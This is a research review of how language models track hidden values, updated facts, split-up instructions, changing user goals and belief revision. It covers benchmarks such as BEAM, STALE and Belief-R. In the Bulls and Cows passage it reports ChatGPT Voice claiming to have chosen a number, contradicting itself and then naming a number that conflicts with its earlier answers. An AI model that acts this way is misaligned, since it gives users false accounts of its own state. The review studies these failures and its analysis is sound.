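For most of the 17 models, the total was close to zero because they said no to almost everything. With ten numbers to choose from, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, saying yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of conversations and to 6 in 20 percent. This good result seems to be luck rather than a sign that the model chose a number and favoured 7, because its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty. A total of 1 wouldn't prove much in any case, since a model could reach it without choosing a number by saying yes to 7 and no to everything else.

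The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.64 and 0.205, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning doesn't help. But they specify the model's acknowledgement word for word, including the claim to have thought of a number. If they supplied that line themselves, the model had no reasoning trace in which to choose a number before it was asked the question.

They also asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished 13.5 percent of games without contradicting itself. That rose only to 21 percent when the researchers told it the object at every step, and to 27.5 percent when they also gave it the correct rankings. Most games still failed when GPT-4o had nothing left to remember, so remembering the object can't be the main difficulty.

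The third test is a mental number trick. The model picks four numbers, repeats the sequence to make eight, and moves some from the front to the back. It then moves the first three into the middle, which always leaves the same number at both ends. It sets the first number aside, and the remaining steps eliminate all the others except the matching number at the end. The last number left should therefore equal the one set aside.

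Most ordinary models got this right less than 6 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 got it right every time and o3-mini 96.7 percent of the time. A reasoning model can do this without having remembered anything, because when the user finally asks for the two numbers, it can make up four numbers, work through all the steps in its reasoning trace and report the result.

### What a reasoning trace changes

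Hangman shows why a written record matters. Suppose the player has uncovered C-A-blank and guesses T. A host who chose CAT must accept the guess, while one who chose CAR must reject it. If the model sees only the public conversation, the text is the same in both cases, so the model cannot tell from it which word it chose. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) use this argument to prove that no model limited to the public conversation can guarantee both to keep a word secret and to stay faithful to it.

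To test this, they stopped each game after four turns and made copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five words that all fitted the game so far, one of which was the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

Four open-weight models passed 2 to 12 percent of the time without their earlier reasoning and 82 to 98 percent with it. A short private note that the model rewrote every turn worked about as well, with 76 to 100 percent, and took up roughly a tenth of the space. But when Qwen3-32B played a patient with a secret illness, it passed only 16 percent of the time, even with all its earlier reasoning.

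Several developers now keep a model's reasoning between turns by default. When they do, a hidden-number test measures whether the model writes the number down in its reasoning and consults it later, rather than whether it can remember the number without writing it down.

Some current products still fail. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice, which runs on GPT-Live (*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, 2026). The assistant claims to have chosen a five-digit number and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. A program checked which numbers were still possible.

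ChatGPT contradicted itself in every game, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT said only two digits were in the right place. It later claimed the number had been 34785, which conflicted with five of its seven answers.

Five games on one account can't give a reliable failure rate, but the researchers' simulations show why failure is so likely. A host that never picked a number, but gave answers consistent with its earlier ones on 95 percent of turns, would still contradict itself in 12 percent of games. If it did so on every turn, its answers would look the same as an honest host's, so consistent play doesn't prove that a model remembered anything.

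Kocakir and Ugurdag solve the problem by having ordinary software choose the number, store it and score the guesses. The software also publishes a coded fingerprint of the number before the first guess, so the player can check afterwards that the number never changed.

### Changed facts in very long conversations

Real users seldom recite hundreds of values, but they do change jobs, plans and addresses over months of conversation. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark with 100 artificial conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens. Of its 2,000 questions about these conversations, 200 concern facts that the user later updated. A judge model gives full, half or no credit for each point an answer should contain.

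The table gives the scores on updated facts. The first figure in each cell is for a model that received the full conversation, or as much of it as would fit. The second is for the same model given only the five exchanges that a search system ranked most relevant.

| Model | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% → 35.0% | 27.6% → 33.8% | 16.4% → 34.2% | 10.0% → 37.5% |
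| GPT-4.1-nano | 27.5% → 37.5% | 10.7% → 28.8% | 15.0% → 34.2% | 5.0% → 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% → 32.5% | 17.1% → 18.0% | 10.7% → 27.8% | 5.0% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.7% → 27.5% | 11.1% → 22.6% | 6.4% → 37.8% | 10.0% → 30.0% |

The lowest scores are the least informative because no model could take in 10 million tokens. Each saw only the most recent part, which may not have included the updated fact. Qwen, which could take in only 128,000 tokens, had the same problem from 500,000 tokens onwards.

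The other three models could read the whole conversation at a million tokens, so their results are more revealing. They averaged 14 percent with the whole conversation and 32 percent with five short extracts from it. The models could use the right passages, but they did so less often when the rest of the conversation was included.

The models did even worse at handling contradictions, where they had to notice and reconcile two incompatible statements a user had made far apart in the conversation. None of the four models scored above 5.3 percent at any length, with or without the search system. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might do much better.

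### Changes that nobody announces

BEAM's updates replace one stated fact with another. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that the user never states directly. For example, a user might say that they cycle to work every day, and months later mention a broken leg. A good assistant would then stop assuming that the user can ride, even though the second remark doesn't mention cycling.

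STALE contains 400 such cases in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the cases, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the leg and the bicycle.

The researchers test each case in three ways. They ask about the fact directly, for example whether the user still cycles to work. They make a request that assumes the old fact is still true, such as asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. Or they make an ordinary request, such as asking for help planning the week's commute. In the table, the first figure is for changes to the same thing and the second is for knock-on effects.

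| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

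Gemini usually answered correctly when asked directly whether an old fact still held, but about two thirds of the time or more, it went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. Memory loss can't explain the gap, because the history was the same in both cases.

Chao and colleagues found a similar gap in LightMem, a system that stores notes about the user and searches them later. For direct questions, it retrieved the new information in 77.5 percent of cases but still answered wrongly in 56.1 percent of those cases. The problem began when the new information arrived, as LightMem often found the related old note but marked only 3.3 percent of such notes as needing an update.

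When new information arrives, the researchers' own system, CUPMem, decides whether each related note still holds, needs replacing or has become uncertain. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, higher than Gemini's. But it remained well behind Gemini on ordinary requests, which are mostly what an assistant receives.

Some of STALE's cases are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, though the user might be on holiday. An assistant that permanently removed cycling from a user's profile because of a broken leg would be making a different mistake, since the leg will heal.

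STALE wouldn't detect that mistake, because every case contains an old fact that no longer holds. An assistant that treated all old information as out of date could score very well. *PACMI* (2026) describes a test of 100 cases, each with six earlier memories. These include a related memory that is still valid, so a system that discards too much also loses marks.

### A limited memory or the wrong choice?

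Wang and Sun interpret their results as evidence of a working memory limit like the one people have. Alternatively, models may have all the information they need but pick the wrong item. These explanations overlap if the executive attention hypothesis is right, because the human limit then comes partly from difficulty picking the right item. Their predictions still differ on whether the model can't access the information and whether separate demands draw on the same limited capacity.

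Most of the evidence favours a failure of selection. The fake exchange in PI-LLM improved accuracy without removing any old values, and in STALE, Gemini could identify facts as outdated but then accepted them in another question. BEAM's search results are more ambiguous, because a shorter text would also help a model with limited capacity. The best evidence for a shared limit is that accuracy fell when models had to report more keys from the same list, though the longer answers might explain the drop.

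Testers could check this by taking a model that has failed PI-LLM and asking it again about a single key it got wrong, with the list still in context and its wrong answer removed. If it now gives the right value, it could already retrieve that value when it failed. Testers could also keep the list the same length but give most of the outdated values their own keys, so that few of them compete with the current values. If accuracy recovered, similarity would be the cause of the errors. Otherwise, the cause would be the amount of material.

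## Why do models do worse when a task is spread over several turns?

Models do much worse when a user gives them a task in pieces than when they receive the same details all at once, even if none of the details change. For example, someone planning the dinner might ask for a menu, then mention the four guests, then the vegetarian, and finally the budget of 80 pounds. By the last message, the model can read everything it needs.

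### One problem, five conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions from existing tests into pieces they call shards. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

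This problem becomes five shards: the question of when Jay will be ready, his preparation for a fight with his sister, his rate of 20 snowballs an hour, his target of 60, and the melting. The researchers used the shards in four kinds of conversation and compared the results with those for the original problem.

| Condition | What the user sends |
|---|---|
| Full | The original problem in one message |
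| Concat | All five shards in one message, as a list |
| Sharded | One shard per message, with a reply from the model after each |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a last message that repeats all five shards |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, along with all the earlier ones |

In Full and Concat, the model is told about the melting before it writes anything. In Sharded, it might answer after the fourth message that Jay needs 60/20 = 3 hours. If it starts again when the user then mentions the melting, it will get 5 hours. But it might instead adjust its old answer by adding the 1.2 hours needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in 3 hours. The resulting total of 4.2 hours is too low because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

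In Recap, the user repeats everything and the model tries again, with the 4.2 hours still in the conversation. In Snowball, the message about melting also repeats the other four shards, but the model's earlier answer of 3 hours is still in the conversation.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, picking the shard that best fits the conversation and rewording it. Nobody tells the tested model that more details are coming. A conversation ends when the model answers correctly or no shards are left, so a model can have several tries in Sharded but gets only one in Full.

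### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues prepared 600 instructions for six tasks and ran each instruction ten times per condition on 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The table shows GPT-4.1's results in three of the conditions. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give scores out of 100.

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
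|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call the right software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a data table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39 percent from Full to Sharded. Scores in Concat averaged 95 percent of those in Full, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

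The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models were already much less reliable with just two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference.

However, a long exchange doesn't by itself lower scores. The same two models translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. Each new pair of sentences only adds to the translation, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

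### Less able or less reliable?

The ten runs per instruction allowed the researchers to separate a model's best performance from its consistency. They defined two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent from Full to Sharded. The same model with the same instruction typically scored 50 points higher in a good run than in a bad one. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose reliability and only a little ability.

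That conclusion depends heavily on the measures. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one that succeeds in all ten. If splitting an instruction cut a model's chance of success from 90 percent to 30 percent, its measured aptitude would hardly fall and its measured unreliability would rise sharply, though most people would say the model had become worse at the task.

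The variation between runs is real, though, and developers can't easily remove it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. With its temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points in Full but about 30 in Sharded, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

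### Answering before the question is complete

Laban and colleagues' main explanation is that models answer too early, guess the missing details, and then build on that answer. In the coding and maths conversations, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth.

This comparison doesn't show that waiting causes success. A conversation ends at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt is always in the last turn. If the researchers measured progress against the actual length of each conversation, all of those successes would count as late attempts.

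The length of the answers is better evidence of patching. In four tasks, the final attempts in Sharded were 20 to 300 percent longer than the answers in Full and Concat. Even correct programs were 27 percent longer in Sharded than in Full, averaging 850 characters against 668. A model that started over with each new shard would have no obvious reason to write a longer final program.

Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message. By the eighth summary, 20 percent of the citations were to documents from the latest message and 8 percent were to documents from the second and third messages.

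### Repeating what the user said

Recap and Snowball are attempts to remedy the problem by repeating the user's information. The researchers tried them on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

Recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, and Snowball recovered less than a fifth. Recap is hard to use in practice because an assistant can't identify the user's last message in advance.

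Recap helps explain the loss. Its final message contains the same information as the list in Concat, which GPT-4o handled correctly 90.9 percent of the time. When the earlier conversation came before that message, GPT-4o's score was 76.6 percent. The model can't have forgotten details that the user had just repeated, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered its score. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new chat and put everything in one message.

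### Removing what the model said

At each turn, the model's input includes its own earlier replies, including any wrong answers. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced those replies with a short placeholder and kept the user's messages. This restored part of the models' lost accuracy on 103 of Laban and colleagues' maths problems. In some of the cases that improved, the model had originally invented a detail early on and carried it through to its final answer.

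Huang and colleagues also tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on 350 real conversations, with GPT-5 as the judge. For three of the four, response quality was about the same or better when each earlier reply was cut to a one-sentence summary than when the full history was kept. The placeholder matched the full history in this way for only one model, and deleting the whole history did so for none. The earlier replies in this test came from whichever assistant the user had originally talked to. When the history contained the tested model's own replies instead, the placeholder often did about as well as the full text.

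Removing a model's earlier replies can do harm, depending on what the user asks next. GPT-5 classed 36.4 percent of the later user messages as new requests that made sense alone, and for these the earlier replies made little difference. The other messages followed up on something earlier, and GPT-5.2's answers to them without the history won only about 30 percent of comparisons. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." A model that can't see its own list can't tell which reference to replace.

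Removing the assistant's earlier replies is therefore a poor remedy when an explanation is interrupted. Suppose the user cuts the dinner budget to 50 pounds during the fish lesson. The assistant's replies are the only record of which dishes it chose and which step it had reached, so it loses its place if they are removed. But they also contain sums based on the old budget of 80 pounds, which it may reuse if they stay. A summary could record the menu and the current step and leave out the sums, but the system has to write it without knowing what the user will ask next.

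Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose, for each message, whether to give GPT-5.2 its earlier replies. The classifier kept over 99 percent of the performance but saved only 13 percent of the tokens, and it was not very accurate at predicting when the replies would help.

The researchers call the harm from earlier replies context pollution, and a judge model found it in 14.3 percent of GPT-5.2's responses. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler text of the same length, all 96 cases of the three most common kinds of context pollution disappeared.

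Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the replies causes the problem, rather than their length. But the result was almost guaranteed, since a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in the text. It also doesn't show whether the new responses were any better.

### How much do the earlier replies explain?

A larger experiment from September 2026 suggests that removing a model's earlier replies helps only slightly on average. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used all six of Laban and colleagues' tasks and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 over 2,973 conversations.

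A single reply sometimes mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, so luck probably accounts for some of these gains. To check this, the researchers replayed some of Qwen3-14B's conversations without edits, and the edited versions still did better on average.

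The small average may hide larger gains and losses that cancel out. A replay also keeps the user's messages unchanged, so the user may seem to answer a question that the model can no longer see, and the user's information is still scattered across several messages. Concat avoids these problems by putting the information in one place with no earlier replies, and it removes nearly all of the loss. Neither repeating the user's information nor deleting the model's replies works as well alone.

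### Did the model misunderstand the user?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the problem to the conversation itself. They argue that an early guess is reasonable, since developers train models to be helpful and users dislike endless questions. The guess causes problems when it is wrong and the simulated user doesn't object. If the model says that Jay needs 3 hours, a person would probably reply that it had forgotten the melting. The simulated user just states the next fact, and the model may treat that as approval of its answer.

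Liu and colleagues divide the model's task into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to do a task it understands, and the second is its ability to work out the task from the conversation. They argue that when a user spreads the details over several turns, the first stays about the same and the second gets worse.

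Liu and colleagues add a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows guidelines drawn from earlier failures. One is to assume that a user who hasn't approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. They report that adding the mediator significantly reduces the loss in performance.

Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That doesn't fit Laban and colleagues' test, in which the last message completes the information and models do well when given the same shards as a list. Liu and colleagues support their claim by saying that models of every size lose about 60 percent of their performance, but in Laban and colleagues' results, the models keep roughly 60 percent.

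Training seems to help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used one copy of a model as a teacher and another as a student. The teacher receives the complete task in one message, while the student receives the same details over several turns and learns to respond as the teacher would. With this training, models with 3 to 14 billion weights reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

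### When the user's goal changes

Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations backwards from problems with known answers. By the last message, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for, so the known answer still applies.

Along the way, the user makes three kinds of change. In the dinner example, a reveal would be mentioning the vegetarian, a revision would be lowering the budget, and a switch would be moving from the menu to a shopping list for the same guests. Each kind occurs twice, so a conversation has up to seven user messages. For five of the nine models tested, the table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, first with the original problem in one message and then with the changes.

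| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.1 tended to use up its allowance of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching through files, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it always lost track of the user. The researchers raised the allowance to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, so the software results aren't a fair comparison between models.

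In maths and database queries, switches lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96 percent in maths with two reveals, 97 with two revisions and 87.5 with two switches. On database queries, it normally scored 80 percent, but this fell to 76 with two reveals, 77 with two revisions and 65 with two switches. In web research, reveals lowered scores the most, with GPT 5.5 falling from 65 to 46 percent.

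The three-point loss from reveals in maths is much smaller than the losses Laban and colleagues found. GPT 5.5 is a newer model, and it received the task in fewer pieces. The simulated user also introduced new details with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention," which signal that the model's last answer may need to change. Liu and colleagues say this signal is missing from Laban and colleagues' conversations. A tester could add the same phrase to the original snowball conversation and measure how much of the loss remains.

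### Newer models and rejected suggestions

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues reran four of Laban and colleagues' tasks in September 2026. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 problems. Eight models averaged 91.7 percent when they got all of a problem's details in one message and 55.4 percent when the details were spread over several turns. The table gives both scores for four of the models, rounded to whole percentages.

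| Model | Python functions | Maths | Database queries | Software functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95 → 81 | 98 → 74 | 93 → 43 | 96 → 49 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash now lose very little performance when they write Python functions over several turns. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may be responsible. These results show that the loss isn't inevitable, though it remains large in the other tasks.

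Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database problems. This is suspicious because models of such different strength would seldom finish so close together by chance. Something in the conversations or the scoring may be limiting them all. Missing information can't be the only cause, because one of the five, Gemma 4, improved after training on similar conversations, from 42 to 64 percent on database queries and from 40 to 83 percent on software functions. The training may have taught it the form of answer the test requires as well as how to follow the user.

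Intent-Eval also includes changes that the user suggests and then withdraws. In one problem, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. Partway through, the user suggests two bags instead, which would cost $150. The user then tells the model to ignore the suggestion, so the correct answer is still $300.

| What happened partway through | Average score |
|---|---|
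| Nothing | 55.4% |
| The user asked two questions about the same detail | 51.0% |
| The user proposed a change and accepted it | 49.9% |
| The user proposed a change and rejected it | 47.4% |

More than half of the accuracy loss after a rejection also occurred when the user only asked questions. But rejected proposals did extra harm, which grew with repetition. In a test of four models, four rounds of questions lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and four rejected proposals lowered it by 20.8. Even within a single message, rejected proposals reduced average accuracy from 91.7 to 84.2 percent.

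In a problem about two people's earnings, the user proposed raising one person's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. This resembles proactive interference, except that the user never adopted the competing number.

To see how common such mistakes were, Chen and colleagues looked at problems that a model solved in the undisturbed conversation but failed after a rejection. The rejected content appeared in 60 percent of the wrong responses. That probably overstates how often models used it, because the automatic check also covered explanations and comments, where a model might mention the 2 bags only to say it was ignoring them.

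Chen and colleagues adapted the teacher-and-student training from *Found in Conversation* so that the teacher always sees the task as it stands after the user's decision. Across four models, the average score rose from 40.3 to 51.1 percent, still far below what the same models achieve with a single message.

### Knowing an instruction and following it

A wrong reply alone doesn't show whether a model lost track of an instruction or failed to apply it. Earlier benchmarks found signs of both problems. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) alternated between several tasks in one long conversation. Models that did well on the tasks separately struggled when switching between them. Some models with short context windows and a separate memory system did at least as well as models with much longer windows.

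*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests four abilities: following an instruction given at the start of the conversation, using information from the user (such as a guest being vegetarian) when it becomes relevant, editing a text through several versions, and staying consistent with earlier replies. The best score at the time was 41.4 percent, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Chi Han, 2025) separated recalling instructions from using them. Models could repeat earlier instructions almost word for word but often failed when they had to combine several or resolve a conflict between them, which suggests that storing the instructions wasn't the main difficulty.

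Tack and colleagues found a case in which models did lose track of what the user wanted. After every message in the maths conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal. It was right 98 percent of the time with two reveals and 96 percent with two revisions, but only 82 percent with two switches.

They also tried restating the user's current request in full with every message. With two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent when the original problem was given in one message. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to track the current request. The last five points might reflect trouble carrying out the request even when it was restated, but with 100 problems the difference could easily be chance. Snowball, which also repeats the user's information at every turn, recovered much less of the loss for GPT-4o.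 In that test the user never changed the goal, so a reminder had less to correct, and the model's premature answers were still in the conversation.

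## Do models change a conclusion only when the evidence requires it?

Suppose the assistant has ruled out sea bass for the dinner because the shop has run out of it and because adding it to the mushroom pie and the lemon tart would bring the bill to 58 pounds, over the 50-pound budget. The user then says to forget about the budget. The assistant should still leave sea bass off the menu, because the shop has none.

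Most of the updates in the tests so far, including the retractions that Zou and colleagues sent to web agents, were meant to change what the model did. A model could do fairly well by changing its answer after every update, so a tester also needs updates that should not change the answer.

### Adding, revising and withdrawing beliefs

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the dominant theory of belief revision, now called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, AGM represents a state of belief as a logically closed set of sentences, meaning it contains everything that follows from its members. Someone who believes that the budget is 50 pounds and that the menu costs 58 therefore also believes that the menu is over budget. A sentence is either in the set or not, so the theory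 does not represent degrees of belief.

There are three operations. Expansion, written K + A, adds the sentence A to the set K, along with anything that now follows. Contraction, K ÷ A, withdraws A without adding its opposite. Revision, K ∗ A, adds a sentence that may conflict with the old ones and removes enough of them to avoid a contradiction. It combines the other two:

K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

Here ¬A means "not A". If the assistant believes the budget is 80 pounds and learns it is 50, it first gives up the belief that the budget isn't 50. This requires giving up the belief that it is 80. The assistant then adds the belief that the budget is 50. "Forget about the budget" calls only for a contraction, which leaves the assistant with no belief about the budget.

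The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight rules for rational revision. The rule usually called success requires the revised beliefs to include the new sentence. Consistency rules out contradictions unless the old beliefs or the new sentence already contained one. Inclusion rules out adding anything that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new sentence together. Vacuity requires keeping all the old beliefs if the new sentence doesn't contradict them.

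These rules don't determine which beliefs to give up when there is a conflict. If the user says that the sea bass menu fits the budget after all, the assistant must be wrong about either the price or the budget, and logic alone can't determine which.

Philosophers also dispute recovery, the rule that someone who withdraws a belief and then adds it back regains all the original beliefs. Suppose the assistant believes that a guest is allergic to prawns, and therefore that a guest has a food allergy. If the user withdraws the claim that any guest has a food allergy, the assistant must also drop its belief about prawns. If the user later says that a guest does have a food allergy, recovery restores the belief about prawns, although the guest might be allergic to nuts.

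### A record of reasons

AGM theory keeps no record of why anyone holds a belief. The computer scientist Jon Doyle had taken a different approach in 1979 with the truth maintenance system, a program that stores justifications for its conclusions. When something changes, it uses these records to trace the consequences. For the dinner, it might store two entries:

- No sea bass, because the menu would cost 58 pounds and the budget is 50.
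- No sea bass, because the shop has run out.

When the user withdraws the budget, the program strikes out the entry that depends on it and checks whether another entry supports the same conclusion. The shop is still out of sea bass, so the conclusion stays. If the user then says the report about the shop was a mistake too, nothing supports the conclusion, so the program withdraws it.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the budget was the only reason to think the sea bass too expensive. AGM theory treats "the sea bass is too expensive" as a belief like any other, and its postulates permit keeping it after the budget is removed, whereas Doyle's system would drop it. Tests that remove evidence generally follow Doyle and count an answer as correct only if the remaining evidence supports it.

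A language model in an ordinary chat has no such list, so it has to work out from the conversation which conclusions depend on which reasons.

### Two ways to score 50 percent

If half the cases in a test call for a new answer and half for the old one, a model that never changes its answer scores 50 percent. So does a model that always changes its answer, as long as it picks the right new one when a change is needed. A test with only one kind of case would give one of these models a perfect score.

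*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) presents Belief-R, an early test of whether models change a conclusion when new evidence requires it and keep it otherwise. The test is based on the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne introduced in 1989. In one example, the model is told that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late.

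The model then gets a further premise and has to choose between three answers: she will study late in the library, she won't, or she may or may not. When people are told that she will study late if the library stays open, most become unsure, because the library might close. When they are told that she will study late if she has some textbooks to read, most stick to their conclusion, since the essay is reason enough.

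GPT-4 models wrote the premises from an existing collection of everyday causes and effects. Five people answered each question, and Wilie and colleagues kept the questions on which at least four agreed. That left 1,074 questions where the conclusion should change and 670 where it should stay. The table shows how some of the larger models performed when they answered without written reasoning.

| Model | Should change | Should stay | Average |
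|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.5% | 55.2% | 34.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, but it was barely above the 50 percent a model would get by never changing its conclusion. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference on average.

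Wilie and colleagues report a trade-off, in which models that are better at changing their conclusions are worse at keeping them. That pattern doesn't require two competing skills. Let u be the chance that a model answers "may or may not" when it should, and m the chance that it does so when it shouldn't. If it makes no other kind of mistake, its average score is

(u + (1 − m)) / 2 = 1/2 + (u − m)/2

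A model that answers "may or may not" equally often in both halves scores 50 percent overall, whatever the rate. If it gives that answer more often without getting better at telling the cases apart, one half's score rises and the other's falls by the same amount. GPT-4 Turbo gave the answer in 16.8 percent of the cases that called for it and in at most 13.3 percent of the others, so the new premise hardly affected its choice. But both scores can rise together. Asking Mixtral to make a plan before answering raised its scores to 44.0 and 53.1 percent.

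A literal reading of the question could also explain the low scores for changing. The question asks what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises were true. Read literally, the premise about opening hours only adds another condition under which the woman will study late. It doesn't cancel the rule about the essay, so it still follows that she will. The vacuity rule gives the same result, because the new premise doesn't contradict the old conclusion. Belief-R marks this answer wrong because most people read the premise as a requirement. A model that always answered literally would therefore score zero in the half that calls for a change and 100 percent in the other half, and Llama 3 came fairly close to that.

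### Taking a premise away

Later tests changed the evidence explicitly, which left less room for disagreement. In *ReviseQA* (2025), Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add or remove facts and rules in a logic problem over several turns, and the model has to reconsider its conclusion each time. They report that current models often failed to stay logically consistent.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) uses plain-English logic problems from two existing datasets, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The model says whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, then answers again after one small edit to the premises. The edit adds support for the statement, adds a fact that defeats it, removes its support, or adds something irrelevant.

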